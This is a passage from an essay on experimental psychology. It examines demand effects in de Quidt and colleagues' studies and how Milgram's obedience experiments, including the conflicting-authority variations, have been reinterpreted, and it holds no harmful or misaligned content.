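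The weak sentences gave much tighter bounds, from 530 to 588 points. Unpaid participants who read that the researchers expected less work did slightly more than those who read that they expected more, but the difference was small enough to be chance. De Quidt and colleagues averaged the two unpaid groups before calculating these bounds.

### When the bounds hold

The method works only if people go along with the researchers' wishes, or at least don't defy them, so a request for more must not lead to less. De Quidt and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity. They checked it in an experiment where 999 people played a game once normally and then again with a strong request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved the other way.

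A second assumption, bounding, is harder to check, because nobody observes the natural action. It requires the added sentence to be at least as convincing as whatever the study already suggests. De Quidt and colleagues show why with a model of a participant's beliefs. Belief runs from −1, when she is sure that the researchers want less, to +1, when she is sure that they want more, and 0 means that she has no idea. Each hint has a strength on the same scale, depending on how likely she thinks it is to be informative. A hint of strength *s* from the study and a sentence of strength *t* combine to give a belief of:

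(*s* + *t*) / (1 + *st*)

Suppose a study contains a hint that the researchers want more (*s* = 0.3), and a participant then reads a sentence saying they want less (*t* = −0.5). Her belief is −0.2 / 0.85, or about −0.24. She now leans towards "less", so her behaviour falls below her natural action and gives a valid lower bound on it. If she half ignores the sentence, and *t* is only −0.2, her belief is 0.1 / 0.94, or about +0.11. She still thinks the researchers want more, so her behaviour stays above her natural action and the supposed lower bound is too high.

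When researchers tell participants what they want a study to show, there is a serious risk that participants who expect deception will discount the statement. These participants may habitually look for the real purpose behind the stated one, as the participant who told Orne that psychologists always lie presumably did.

De Quidt and colleagues couldn't test the bounding assumption directly, so they looked at earlier studies that had changed the dictator game in ways that might affect participants' guesses, mostly by making choices more anonymous. On average, those changes reduced giving by about 21%. People who read a weak sentence asking for less gave 17% less than those who read one asking for more, and with the strong sentences the difference was 42%. The weak sentences therefore look about as powerful as a typical unintended cue in this game, though two of the earlier studies had found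 larger effects. The comparison is only a rough guide because anonymity also affects giving for other reasons, such as concern for reputation.

The third assumption matters only for comparing tasks or groups of people. A wide gap between *a*⁻ and *a*⁺ shows only that guesses could have a large effect in an ordinary study. To conclude that they do, a researcher must assume that larger gaps go with larger hidden effects, an assumption de Quidt and colleagues call monotone sensitivity. In their model, it holds if two groups differ only in how much they want to please the researcher, but it may not hold if the groups start with different guesses.

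### How far people moved

For six of the 11 tasks, the next table shows the difference in behaviour between people who read that the researchers wanted more of it and people who read that they wanted less. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people ordinarily vary. A negative number means that behaviour moved in the opposite direction to what the researchers said they wanted.

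| Task | Weak sentence | Strong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing keys without pay | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys for pay | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Reporting the results of ten coin flips | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Investing in a risky project | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Giving money in the dictator game | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Returning money to someone who sent it | 0.29 | 1.06 |

Across all 11 tasks, the weak sentences made an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations, and for most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. The strong sentences made an average difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and the difference was significant for every task.

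Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson also found only modest effects in a 2017 working paper that de Quidt and colleagues discuss. Their surveys about free speech, partisan news and racial bias in hiring used sentences much like the weak ones above. In the hiring study, they told some participants that the researchers expected applicants with white-sounding names to receive more interviews because of white people's historical advantages. They told others to expect the opposite because companies want more diverse staff. The similar results are reassuring because political surveys and economic games have little in common apart from the method.

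Participants' guesses may still matter. De Quidt and colleagues ran their studies online, with no experimenter nearby looking hopeful or worried, and they expected that responses might differ in a laboratory. The strong sentences also show that participants will change their behaviour a good deal if researchers ask plainly enough.

### Why knowing the hypothesis may change little

To produce the result a researcher wants, a participant has to notice what it is, want to help and be able to. De Quidt and colleagues' model has a part for each of these. The participant forms a belief about what the researchers want, which I will call *E*, on the scale from −1 to +1. She has some desire to please them, φ, and she also has her own reasons to choose her natural action. If moving away from that action costs her more and more the further she goes, at a rate *k*, the simplest version of the model has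 her move by:

φ*E* / *k*

A participant changes her response only if she has some idea what the researchers want and cares about it. Even then, the change is small if *k* is large.

Some effects may be small because participants did not notice the added sentences. In de Quidt and colleagues' online panel, chosen to represent the US population, about 65% of people failed an attention test, and those who passed responded more to the added sentences. Participants can also notice part of a procedure without understanding its purpose. Page (1969) made this point about experiments that pair words with pleasant or unpleasant material. A participant may notice the pairing but not realise that the experimenter expects it to change how she rates the words.

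But noticing can't easily explain why the strong sentences affected behaviour more than the weak ones. After the task, de Quidt and colleagues asked participants what they thought the researchers wanted to find. Both kinds of sentence shifted the answers by about the same amount, yet the strong ones had more than four times the effect on behaviour. The question allowed only two answers, so it didn't measure how certain participants were. Still, it seems likely that many people who read a weak sentence understood it and saw no reason to act on it.

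Earlier studies had also found that participants who knew what the experimenter wanted did not always help. Fenton describes a verbal conditioning experiment by Holmes in which 30 participants worked out which words the experimenter was rewarding, but only 14 of them consistently used those words. Holmes also found that people who had taken part in more experiments were more willing to help and thought psychological research was more scientific and valuable.

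Cowan and Komorita found a similar gap with a single questionnaire. They used it to measure some people's opinions after a persuasive message and other people's beliefs about what the experimenter expected. The second group's answers agreed more with the message. Some participants evidently knew that the experimenter hoped for more agreement than they were willing to give.

Fenton then tested whether people who think well of psychological research are more willing to help the experimenter. He measured students' attitudes to research and had them read a message in favour of vivisection (experiments on live animals). All the groups moved towards the message, but students who thought better of research moved further. Fenton attributed this to their greater willingness to help. But vivisection is itself a kind of research, so students who valued research may simply have found the arguments more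 convincing. Students' opinions of vivisection before they read the message were not significantly related to their attitudes to research, which makes this alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out.

People may also refuse to help because they resent the attempt to influence them. Fenton repeats an anecdote from Goldberg about a woman who could choose between judging weights and tasting bitter solutions. She chose the solutions because she disliked psychology and knew the experimenter wanted her to pick the weights. Only 5% of de Quidt and colleagues' participants defied the request, but the participants were doing paid work online and may have had little reason to resent it.

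Helping the researchers can also conflict with looking good. In the dictator game, the strong request to give more raised the average gift from 28 cents to 43, while the request to give less lowered it only to 25. Complying with either request helps the researchers, but giving more looks generous and giving less looks mean. In the investment task, where neither choice looks kinder, the two requests had about equal effects. This fits Rosenberg's idea that people care how they appear, but the dictator game also leaves less room to move down from 28 cents than up, particularly for anyone already giving nothing.

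How much people respond to a request can depend on their ability to comply. In the key-pressing task, asking people to work harder added 256 points for those who were unpaid but 64 for those earning a cent per 100 points. The paid group was already working fast, and each extra point presumably took more effort than the last. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that participants valued pleasing the researchers about as much as a 20% increase in that pay rate. Their estimate depends on the assumption that the strong sentences left no doubt about what the researchers wanted.

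A participant who wants to help the researcher must also know which behaviour would support the hypothesis. In many experiments, researchers predict a difference between two groups, but each participant sees only one version. Suppose a researcher expects people to give less when the recipient doesn't know about the game. Someone in that group who has never heard of the other version can't tell whether giving $3 would help or harm the hypothesis. De Quidt and colleagues suggest that researchers could deal with this by telling participants which group they are in and what the comparison is.

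The weak sentences ("We expect") inform participants of the researchers' hopes and leave them to decide what to do about it. The strong sentences ("You will do us a favor") make a request, and someone who grants it is no longer acting on a guess. She may be deferring to the researchers as an authority, or she may just be doing a small kindness for people who asked. The larger effect of the strong sentences therefore can't be read as the effect of a more confident guess.

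Whether a researcher should try to remove the effect of participants' beliefs about what she wants depends on what she is studying. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer. Workers who receive a bonus may work harder partly because they take it as a sign of what their employer wants, and a researcher measuring the full effect of bonuses should include that response. But when the designer is also the authority, changing participants' beliefs about what that person wants affects both roles at once, so the experiment can't show whether participants were deferring to the authority or following a guess about what the designer wanted.

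## What do people do when two authorities give opposite orders?

A researcher can also leave participants' beliefs about the study alone and give them two authorities who want incompatible things. Their choice then shows which authority they follow, as long as nothing else favours either act. Stanley Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports several experiments that come close to this design. He ran them at Yale in 1961 and 1962 as variations on a single procedure.

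Each participant arrived for what he thought was a study of memory and drew lots with another man to decide who would teach and who would learn. The other man was an accountant working for Milgram, and he always became the learner because both slips were marked "Teacher". The experimenter, a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The participant tested him on word pairs and gave him a shock for each mistake, going up one switch at a time from 15 volts to 450. The shocks were fake, but the learner protested on a fixed schedule. He grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, screamed at 270 and fell silent after 330. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter had four replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused, the session ended.

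In Experiment 5, the baseline for the later variations, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts. Even if they all believed the shocks were real, this result can't show whether they were responding to the man who gave the order or to what he said, because an authority always gave the order and the order was always to go on. Milgram therefore changed who gave the orders, who sat in the chair and which of them wanted to stop. The table uses the numbering in his book. Some of the counts come from the original data sheets, which Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked in the Yale archive for *Meta-Milgram* (2014).

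| Experiment | Who wanted to go on | Who wanted to stop | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | experimenter | learner | 40 | 26 reached 450 volts |
| 7 | experimenter, by telephone | learner | 40 | 9 reached 450 volts |
| 12 | learner | experimenter | 20 | all stopped at 150 volts |
| 13 | ordinary man | learner | 20 | 4 reached 450 volts |
| 14 | ordinary man | experimenter, in the learner's chair | 20 | all stopped at 150 volts |
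| 15 | one experimenter | the other experimenter and the learner | 20 | 1 stopped before 150 volts, 18 at 150 and 1 at 165 |
| 16 | one experimenter | the other experimenter, in the learner's chair | 20 | 13 reached 450 volts |

### Changing who gives the order

In Experiment 12, the learner cried out in pain but wanted to continue. At 150 volts the experimenter told participants to stop because of the learner's heart condition. The learner objected that a friend of his had continued to the end, and that stopping now would be an affront to his manliness. Nobody gave him another shock. In Experiment 5, by contrast, most people had given 165 volts to a man who was begging them to stop. Milgram concluded that people respond to who gives an order, not to what it tells them to do. He also admitted that swapping the two roles had changed too much at once to show exactly why people stopped.

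In Experiment 12, the experimenter told the learner that continuing the study would be valuable, but that he would allow no more shocks. A participant who mainly wanted the study to succeed therefore had some reason to go on, but nobody did. This is slight evidence that participants were deferring to the order rather than trying to produce useful results. It is only slight because the experimenter had also made it plain that he wanted to stop.

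In Experiment 13, an ordinary man gave the order to continue. The experimenter explained the task without saying how strong the shocks should be, then left the room because of a telephone call. A second confederate (someone secretly working for the researcher), posing as another participant, proposed as his own idea that they raise the shock one step after every mistake. He kept insisting on it, but 16 of the 20 participants refused to go to the end.

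When 16 participants refused, the confederate offered to give the shocks himself. Almost all of them protested, and five tried to disconnect the generator or held him back. One large man lifted the confederate out of his chair and threw him into a corner. In other versions of the experiment, people who defied the experimenter stayed polite to him.

Milgram took Experiment 13 as evidence that an order loses its force without an authority behind it. Yet he also reports that most of those who refused assumed the experimenter would have wanted them to refuse. They may have refused because the man giving the orders had no right to, or because they were deferring to the absent experimenter, whose wishes they had guessed.

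In a similar condition in the archive, the experimenter again left the room, but this time he gave the confederate authority to choose the shock levels. Haslam and colleagues count 11 of 20 participants who went to 450 volts, compared with 4 of 20 when the confederate only suggested the levels. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Being appointed can apparently give an ordinary man much of the experimenter's power. But the appointment also gives the participant reason to think the experimenter will accept whatever levels the man chooses, so it changes both the confederate's rank and the participant's guess about what the experimenter wants.

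In Experiment 14, an ordinary man gave orders that the experimenter opposed. The man, a confederate whom the book calls Mr. March, said he was afraid of the shocks and would take part only if he saw someone else go first. The experimenter agreed to sit in the chair. At 150 volts the experimenter asked to be let out, but Mr. March insisted that they continue. Every participant stopped, and many ran next door to unstrap the experimenter.

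These participants said they had acted out of kindness and would have stopped for anyone. Milgram thought they were underestimating their own deference, since so many people had gone on shocking an ordinary man. But most of those people had an experimenter telling them to go on. Experiment 13 is the fairer comparison, because one ordinary man gave the orders and another got the shocks. In that experiment, 16 of 20 refused at some point, so the participants' description of themselves was probably about right.

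### When the experimenter leaves the room

In Experiment 7, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left and gave his orders by telephone. Only 9 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. Some of the others kept giving the weakest shock while assuring him that they were raising it. When people refused him by telephone, he could often get them to continue by returning to the room.

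The study had the same purpose whether or not the experimenter was in the room, so if participants had continued mainly because they thought the research needed it, his departure should have made much less difference. That motive is even less likely to explain why some participants lied to him, because false shock levels would have ruined the data. They seem to have wanted to spare the learner without arguing. In Kelman's terms, the little obedience they still showed was compliance.

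But the experimenter's absence also took away information. Pasqual Gino, a water inspector, telephoned several times and went all the way to 450 volts. He said afterwards that he would not have been nervous if the experimenter had been there to tell him whether to stop, because "You know better than I." For someone like Gino, an experimenter sitting calmly a few feet away is evidence that the learner is safe, so part of the drop from 26 to 9 may reflect people who no longer had that evidence.

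### Does obedience need a clear hierarchy?

Experiment 15 is the clearest case of conflicting authorities in the series. Two men in grey coats, about the same age and height, took turns reading out the instructions, though one had a slightly softer manner. They seemed to agree until 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. Then one told the participant to stop, and the other told him that the experiment required him to go on. One participant said, "I wish you two would make up your minds." Of the 20 participants, 18 stopped at exactly the point where the two men disagreed.

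In Experiment 16, the two experimenters heard by telephone that their other participant had cancelled. They tossed a coin, and the loser took the learner's chair. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out, but this had no more effect than the same demand from an ordinary learner. Of 20 people, 13 (65%) went on to 450 volts, the same proportion as in Experiment 5.

Milgram explained both results by the need for a coherent hierarchy. On his account, people do what the person of highest rank tells them, so they use whatever clues they can find to work out who that is. A very small difference in rank is enough to give one person complete control. If two authorities of equal rank disagree, no coherent order exists and people stop acting altogether.

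The claim that people follow the highest rank fits the experiments with an authority in the learner's chair. The experimenter prevailed over Mr. March, whom he outranked, but lost to his colleague at the desk in Experiment 16, where he had less standing. The weakness is that the ranking is partly inferred from who won. Losing a coin toss and sitting in the learner's chair plausibly reduced the experimenter's authority, but he was still one of the two people running the study. A better test would ask participants, before the experimenters disagreed, who was in charge, and then see whether their answers predicted whom they followed.

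Milgram offers as evidence that people look for a ranking that some participants in Experiment 15 repeatedly tried to find out which experimenter was the boss, though he doesn't say how many. But someone who only wanted to know what the study needed would have asked the same thing.

The idea that a small advantage in rank settles the conflict completely describes individuals better than it describes the group. In Experiment 16, all but one of the 20 people either stopped when the experimenter in the chair demanded it or ignored him completely. But if the advantage decided everything, all 20 should have continued, and seven did not. The advantage seems to have given the man at the desk an experimenter's usual power, and 14 of the 40 people in Experiment 5 had also disobeyed the experimenter.

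The claim that contradictory orders paralyse people has the weakest evidence, because one of the experimenters had ordered participants to stop. Someone unable to act and someone obeying that experimenter would both have stopped at 150 volts. Haslam and colleagues interpret the result as obedience, writing that the benign experimenter "almost completely overrode" his colleague.

Haslam and colleagues found in the archives that Experiment 15 had two parts, and that the first ended at 150 volts. If the researchers ended it there for everyone, stopping at 150 volts was not entirely the participants' decision, although this is hard to reconcile with the man who stopped at 165. In the second part, 4 of 20 people went to 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues don't describe what the experimenters did in that part, so it isn't clear whether these four chose to obey the harsher experimenter or he was by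 then the only one giving orders. Either way, Milgram's statement that nobody took advantage of the order to continue needs a qualification that his book doesn't give.

### Why the contradictory orders can't settle it

Even if the book's figures are complete, Experiment 15 has a design flaw. The order to stop was also what the learner was shouting for, and almost certainly what the participant wanted. Many people in Experiment 5 had argued, sweated and asked permission to stop. A participant who had been hoping for an excuse now had one from an experimenter. He could stop without defying authority, and his behaviour would not show whether he cared about that experimenter's authority at all.

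The order to stop may also have given participants evidence that something was wrong, because an experimenter who says that the learner is in pain and that they can't go on has presumably seen many learners. Stopping is also the cautious choice while two experts argue, since the participant can't undo a shock but can always start again later.

Participants had to guess what the designer wanted. Milgram noticed that people treated "the experiment" as something with demands of its own, and never asked, "Why should the designer be served while the victim suffers?" In Experiment 15, both men spoke for the experiment, one saying that it required them to go on and the other that they couldn't. A participant might have thought that the designer wanted a full set of memory scores, or wanted to see whether people would stop when they got the chance. Two scientists quarrelling in front of a member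 of the public could easily have suggested the second.

The same problem affects the whole table. In the three experiments where all or nearly all the participants did the same thing (12, 14 and 15), they stopped. When an experimenter in the room ordered them to go on, about a third refused, whether the man in the chair was an accountant or a colleague. An authority who tells people to stop hurting someone may get near-perfect obedience because they already want to stop. None of these experiments had an authority order people to stop doing something they enjoyed.

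### Neutral acts and swapped positions

An easy fix would be to repeat Experiment 15 with the experimenters' orders swapped. In the exchange Milgram prints, the man with the softer manner is the one who wants to stop. If people still stopped when the sterner man told them to, their behaviour would not depend on which experimenter they preferred. But they might still stop because of paralysis, sympathy or caution, since stopping would still spare the learner.

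An experiment can separate deference from guesses about what the designer wants only if the two acts are neutral, meaning participants have no reason of their own to prefer one. Suppose participants sort identical cards into a left or a right tray. A supervisor at the desk wants the cards in one tray, and a colleague in a side chair wants them in the other. Participants also read a note in which the researcher who designed the study says which tray she expects most people to use. The percentages below are invented.

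| Supervisor at the desk wants | Colleague in the side chair wants | Designer expects | Cards in the left tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | left | 75% |
| left | right | right | 65% |
| right | left | left | 35% |
| right | left | right | 25% |

An average of 70% of the cards end up in the left tray when the supervisor wants them there, and 30% when he wants them in the right tray, so his order has a 40-point effect against his colleague's. An average of 55% end up in the left tray when the designer expects them there, and 45% when she doesn't, so her expectation has a 10-point effect. As in the adding task, the subtraction largely cancels out a general liking for one tray. Experiment 15 is like having only one of these rows and not knowing what the designer expects.

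The two men would also have to change seats for half of the participants. Otherwise, if the supervisor at the desk had a louder voice, the effect of his voice would look like an effect of the desk. Højmark and colleagues later used a similar swap with language models, exchanging what the authorities wanted instead of where they sat.

Neutral acts would also show whether contradictory orders really stop people from acting. The cards will stay on the table if they do, and will end up in the trays if people are following one supervisor or the other.

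The design has two weaknesses. First, participants may not believe the note, or may trust the man at the desk over the note as a guide to what the designer wants, in which case some of the 40 points would reflect guesses about her wishes. Second, sorting cards demands little of participants. Milgram deliberately chose a painful act to measure how strong a motive obedience could overcome, and people who follow a supervisor's choice of tray might refuse a more serious order from him. A researcher could partly address this by making both trays equally unpleasant, for example by requiring another sheet of Orne's additions for every card. This would give people a reason to refuse both supervisors without giving them a reason to prefer one tray.

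### Children choosing between authorities in stories

The experimenters in Experiment 15 had the same position and apparently the same expertise, so a participant couldn't show which of the two he cared about. Developmental psychologists have separated these qualities by asking children about stories. In *Children's Conceptions of Adult and Peer Authority*, Marta Laupa and Elliot Turiel (1986) looked at whether children think authority comes from being an adult or from having a position at school. Laupa (1991) added knowledge as a third quality in *Children's Reasoning About Three Authority Attributes*. The children chose between people with different combinations of the three, such as an adult with no position and a child whom a teacher had put in charge.

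In both studies, children accepted another child as an authority at school if a teacher had given that child the position. Laupa found in 1995 that children would even accept a younger brother or sister whom adults had put in charge. Being an adult still mattered, especially to younger children. Similarly, the confederate became much more persuasive once the experimenter had given him authority over the shocks.

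Children may have told the interviewer what they thought an adult wanted to hear. But that would probably have led them to side with adults, so it doesn't easily explain why they accepted other children.

A bigger limitation is that these are judgements about what someone in a story should do. Milgram found that people asked to judge his experiment always said the right thing was to disobey. Psychiatrists who read the plan expected almost nobody to reach 450 volts, but the actual rate was about 500 times their estimate, according to Haslam and colleagues. A child who says the pupil in charge should have the last word may still do what the grown-up says when both are standing in front of her.

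## Did Milgram's participants obey orders or help with a study they thought safe?

In Milgram's baseline experiment, 26 of the 40 men went on to 450 volts, but whether they were obeying a harmful order depends on what they thought the switches did. A man was obeying such an order if he believed he was injuring a stranger and carried on because a scientist told him to. But if he assumed that Yale would never let anyone come to harm, he was only doing something unpleasant that he couldn't see the point of, like the people who tore up their sums for Menaker.

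Orne and Holland (1968) argued in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions* that most participants probably assumed the learner was safe. They thought the best clue was the experimenter's calm. Milgram presented the study as routine research on punishment and memory, and nobody suggested that much depended on the results. Yet the experimenter sat taking notes while the learner screamed from the next room to be let out. Participants could conclude that the experimenter was a fanatic, or that he was an ordinary scientist and the learner was all right. Orne and Holland thought the second conclusion much more natural.

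The experimenter also had no obvious need for a volunteer, since he could have worked the switches himself, and he gave the volunteer hardly any training. A participant who noticed these oddities might realise that the study was about him and not the learner.

Orne and Holland compared the experiment to a magic show. A magician straps someone from the audience into a guillotine, chops a cabbage to prove that the blade is sharp, and asks another volunteer to pull the lever. The volunteer may laugh nervously but will pull it, trusting that the magician wouldn't let anyone be hurt.

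On this argument, harmful obedience is hard to study in a laboratory. Participants would refuse to do certain things, but they know that an experimenter isn't allowed to really ask for them. When he does ask, and clearly means it, they take the request as a sign that the act is safe. Orne and Holland therefore doubted that the results applied outside the laboratory. They suggested testing this by asking a secretary to type a letter, tear it up and type it again, and predicted that the secretary would quit after two or three rounds.

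Orne and Holland also reinterpreted one of Milgram's main findings, that fewer participants went to the end as the learner came closer. The share was 66% when the learner could only bang on the wall, 62.5% when they could hear him scream, 40% when he was close by, and 30% when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Milgram thought a distant victim was easier to put out of mind. Orne and Holland replied that a good actor is more convincing at close range. Both accounts predict the decline, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

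One of Orne and Holland's arguments is nearly circular. They concluded that people who continued after the learner had complained of heart trouble can't have believed he was in danger, because no study of memory could justify risking a man's life. But Milgram wanted to find out whether people would obey such an order.

Trust in the university also removes a reason to stop but doesn't supply a reason to go on. A participant who felt sure the learner was safe could still have walked out of a distressing experiment. He may have stayed because the experimenter told him to, because he wanted to help, or because he thought the designer hoped he would finish. Orne and Holland accepted that someone who saw through the deception might not know whether the researchers wanted him to obey or to resist. Looking uncomfortable was the only response that clearly suited the situation.

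### Snakes and acid

In 1939 and 1952, two researchers reported that hypnotised people would reach for venomous snakes and throw acid at an assistant. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated the work at the University of Sydney and added the comparison groups it had lacked. Orne could therefore already point to evidence that people pretending to be hypnotised carried out these tasks as readily as hypnotised people.

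Each participant sat in front of a box with a window. In most groups, the experimenter began by asking the participant to pick up harmless things, such as a piece of chalk and a small tree snake. An assistant in thick gloves then put in a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill, and the experimenter told the participant to pick it up. The experimenters had silently lowered a sheet of glass, which stopped the participant's hand.

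Next, the participant watched concentrated nitric acid eat into a halfpenny for about a minute and had to take the coin out with a bare hand. This acid was real, and a basin of soapy water stood ready. While washing the participant's hand, the experimenter swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour, and he then told the participant to throw the liquid in the assistant's face.

The table shows how many people tried each task.

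| Participants | What the experimenter's manner implied | Snake | Coin | Throwing acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hypnotised students | they would comply | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 students simulating hypnosis | they would comply | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 ordinary students | they would comply | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 ordinary students | they would refuse | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 ordinary students, with no harmless tasks first | varied by mistake | 2 | 1 | 2 |
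| 5 of the hypnotised students, awake the next day | they would probably refuse | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| university colleagues, outside any experiment | they would refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sixth hypnotised student became so upset at a harmless lizard that the experimenters did not go on to the dangerous tasks.

For Milgram's experiments, the useful comparison is between the two groups of ordinary students who began with the harmless tasks. Five of six threw the acid when the experimenter took their compliance for granted, but only one of six did when he seemed to expect a refusal. With groups this small, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The groups also came from different pools, since the more compliant group had already been screened for hypnosis.

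Nearly everyone who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe. They supposed that someone had removed the snake's venom, or that the assistant would duck. Some doubted that the acid was real when they put a hand in it, and one person thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors.

This fits Orne's view that people read a firm request as a promise of safety. But when the experimenter changed his manner, he also changed how hard he pressed people and how plainly he showed what he hoped for, so the comparison can't separate trust from obedience or from a wish to please him. The tasks also differ from Milgram's. The snake and the coin threatened only the participant, who may accept a risk for himself that he wouldn't impose on someone else. The assistant also did not beg him to stop.

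A much older case suggests that people distinguish real acts from pretended ones. Orne and Holland recount the case, which the psychologist Pierre Janet reported in 1889. In front of a distinguished audience, a hypnotised patient stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned their tea with sugar. The students left in charge of her then suggested that she was alone and should undress for a bath. Undressing, unlike the murders, would have been real, and she woke immediately, greatly disturbed.

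### Who believed in the shocks?

For his 1967 doctoral thesis, Holland tested the trust argument by repeating one of Milgram's conditions. When he questioned participants carefully afterwards, three-quarters said they hadn't really believed the deception. He warned a second group in advance that something about the experiment would be fishy, and told a third that the real shocks were only a tenth of what the labels claimed. The top switch would then have given 45 volts, the same as the sample shock Milgram gave his participants at the start.

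The three groups did not differ significantly in how far they obeyed, and all showed signs of severe anxiety. An experimenter who didn't know which group each participant was in could not identify it better than chance. Orne and Holland concluded that Milgram's participants could have seen through the deception and still looked as though they hadn't. But the groups would also match if people obey whether or not they think the shocks are dangerous. The result is ambiguous because so many people in the ordinary group were already sceptical, so the extra information could change little.

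Milgram replied in *Interpreting Obedience* (1972) that saying his participants had sweated, trembled and stuttered to please the experimenter was like saying that haemophiliacs bleed to keep their doctors busy. In his follow-up questionnaire, about 56% of participants said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was. Fewer than 15% thought he probably or certainly wasn't.

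The distress is weaker evidence than Milgram supposed, because people can be upset by something they think is safe. Orne and Evans's participants reported strong emotions too. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* (Russell, 2014) describes the psychologist Don Mixon's view, which falls between the two sides. Mixon thought the participants suffered because they couldn't be certain. They heard a man in agony, but the expert responsible for him said that nothing was wrong. In a role-playing version, Mixon had the experimenter say that the learner's health was irrelevant, and far fewer people predicted that the participant would finish.

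Mixon also noted that everyone disobeyed in the three experiments that made the harm clearest. But in all three, an experimenter wanted to stop and so was no longer calmly vouching for the procedure.

Holland's figures and Milgram's probably differ partly because the two men asked in different ways. A participant can easily tick a box to say that he was fooled, and Orne's pact of ignorance gives him a reason to. Persistent questioning, on the other hand, can plant doubts he didn't have before.

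In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) found an unpublished comparison of believers and doubters by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. The comparison drew on 656 questionnaires, according to spiked's *The Nazis were not 'just following orders'* (2020). In 18 of the 23 variations, people who said they had fully believed the shocks were real stopped at a lower average shock level than everyone else. If belief were unrelated to behaviour, 18 or more variations would show this pattern only about once in 200 times. In remarks that PJ Media (2019) reposted, Perry said that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

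So doubt and obedience were correlated, but the doubt may not have come first. A man who thought he was giving 450 volts to someone screaming has a strong motive to say afterwards that he never believed the shocks were real. Perry and colleagues discuss how reliable the questionnaires are. Participants had less time to develop such an excuse in conversations recorded straight after the sessions, though they could still have done so. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 of these conversations, in which most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner wasn't being harmed.

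In Milgram's questionnaire, about 48% of those who went to the end said they had fully believed in the shocks. A wish for an excuse can't explain that answer, because claiming doubt would have made them look better. Some may have misremembered, but their answers are the best evidence that disbelief doesn't account for all the obedience. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) likewise argue in *True believers* that disbelief can't easily explain what people did in Milgram's experiments and the many replications.

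Disbelief didn't always lead to obedience either. Russell quotes a participant who refused to continue even though he had just told the experimenter he didn't think the learner was getting shocks. When asked why he wouldn't finish, he said, "I can't take that chance." He had already refused, so he had no need to make excuses.

Belief comes in degrees, and someone who is 90% sure that the learner is safe may be willing to keep shocking a stranger but not a friend. Russell's paper describes a version of the experiment in which participants brought a friend or relative, whom Milgram coached to yell from the chair. One man stopped for his brother-in-law but said he would have gone on with a stranger. When Milgram pointed out that the experimenter had given him the same assurances about his brother-in-law, the man agreed but said there was a difference. Another man, Carl, went to 450 volts because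 he thought it was a set-up and that the researchers wouldn't risk the trouble a real injury would cause them. He added that he would have refused to shoot his friend with a gun, even if told the bullets were fake.

Russell also reports that, of 19 obedient participants, 12 said they would accept a sample shock of no more than 195 volts, and none would accept 450. They evidently thought the machine could hurt. But they had felt a real shock from it, so they might have feared the machine and still doubted that it was connected to the learner.

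### A victim who got real shocks

In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King tried to remove the doubt about whether participants thought the study was safe by having psychology students give real shocks to a puppy. According to the blog post *Would you* (2009), they told the students that the puppy was learning to tell one kind of light from another, and the students could see and hear what each shock did.

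According to student notes on Sheridan and King's paper, *Obedience to Authority with an Authentic Victim*, 54% of the men and all of the women who were told to shock a puppy continued to the final shock. Many were distressed, and some wept, paced from foot to foot or tried to coax the puppy out of the way. With only 13 men and 13 women, the difference between the sexes may not mean much. Larsen, Ashlock and colleagues (1974), in *Laboratory aggression where the victim is a small dog*, had 30 students shock a dog and found that women gave less shock than men.

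The puppy's reactions make it hard to argue that people continue only if they think the shocks are fake. But the students could still trust the researchers to prevent serious injury, and they knew that scientists sometimes hurt animals in ways they would never hurt people. A student who thinks painful animal research is acceptable may continue because she wants the study to succeed. The experiment is therefore a much better test of whether people continue because they doubt the shocks are real than of whether they continue because they trust the designer's judgement.

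### Which words kept people going?

Comparing the experimenter's four replies, usually called prods, is another way to find out what motivated participants. If they were obeying orders, the most forceful prod should have worked best.

Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's procedure up to the learner's first demand for release, and Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) looked at what people did after each of the experimenter's prods. After "Please continue", 64% went on, compared with 46% after "The experiment requires that you continue", 10% after "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and none after "You have no other choice, you must go on". One man in Milgram's own sessions answered this last prod with, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America."

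The experimenter always used the prods in the same sequence, which could explain why orders appear to backfire in these results. Only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 hesitant people will refuse whatever the experimenter says, and that each prod has an 80% chance of persuading any of the other 80, regardless of its wording. The first prod persuades 64 people. That leaves 36, of whom 20 can't be persuaded, so the second prod works on only 36% of them. The third works on 11% of those who hear it, and the fourth on 2%. This decline is close to the real pattern, even though all four prods in the example are equally persuasive.

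Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who wrote *Meta-Milgram*), Reicher and Birney dealt with the problem in *Nothing by mere authority* (2014) by giving each participant only one of the prods. They expected the second prod to work best, based on a theory they call engaged followership. It holds that people continue with an unpleasant task because they identify with science, share its aim and accept the experimenter as its representative. They stop if something makes them identify with the learner instead.

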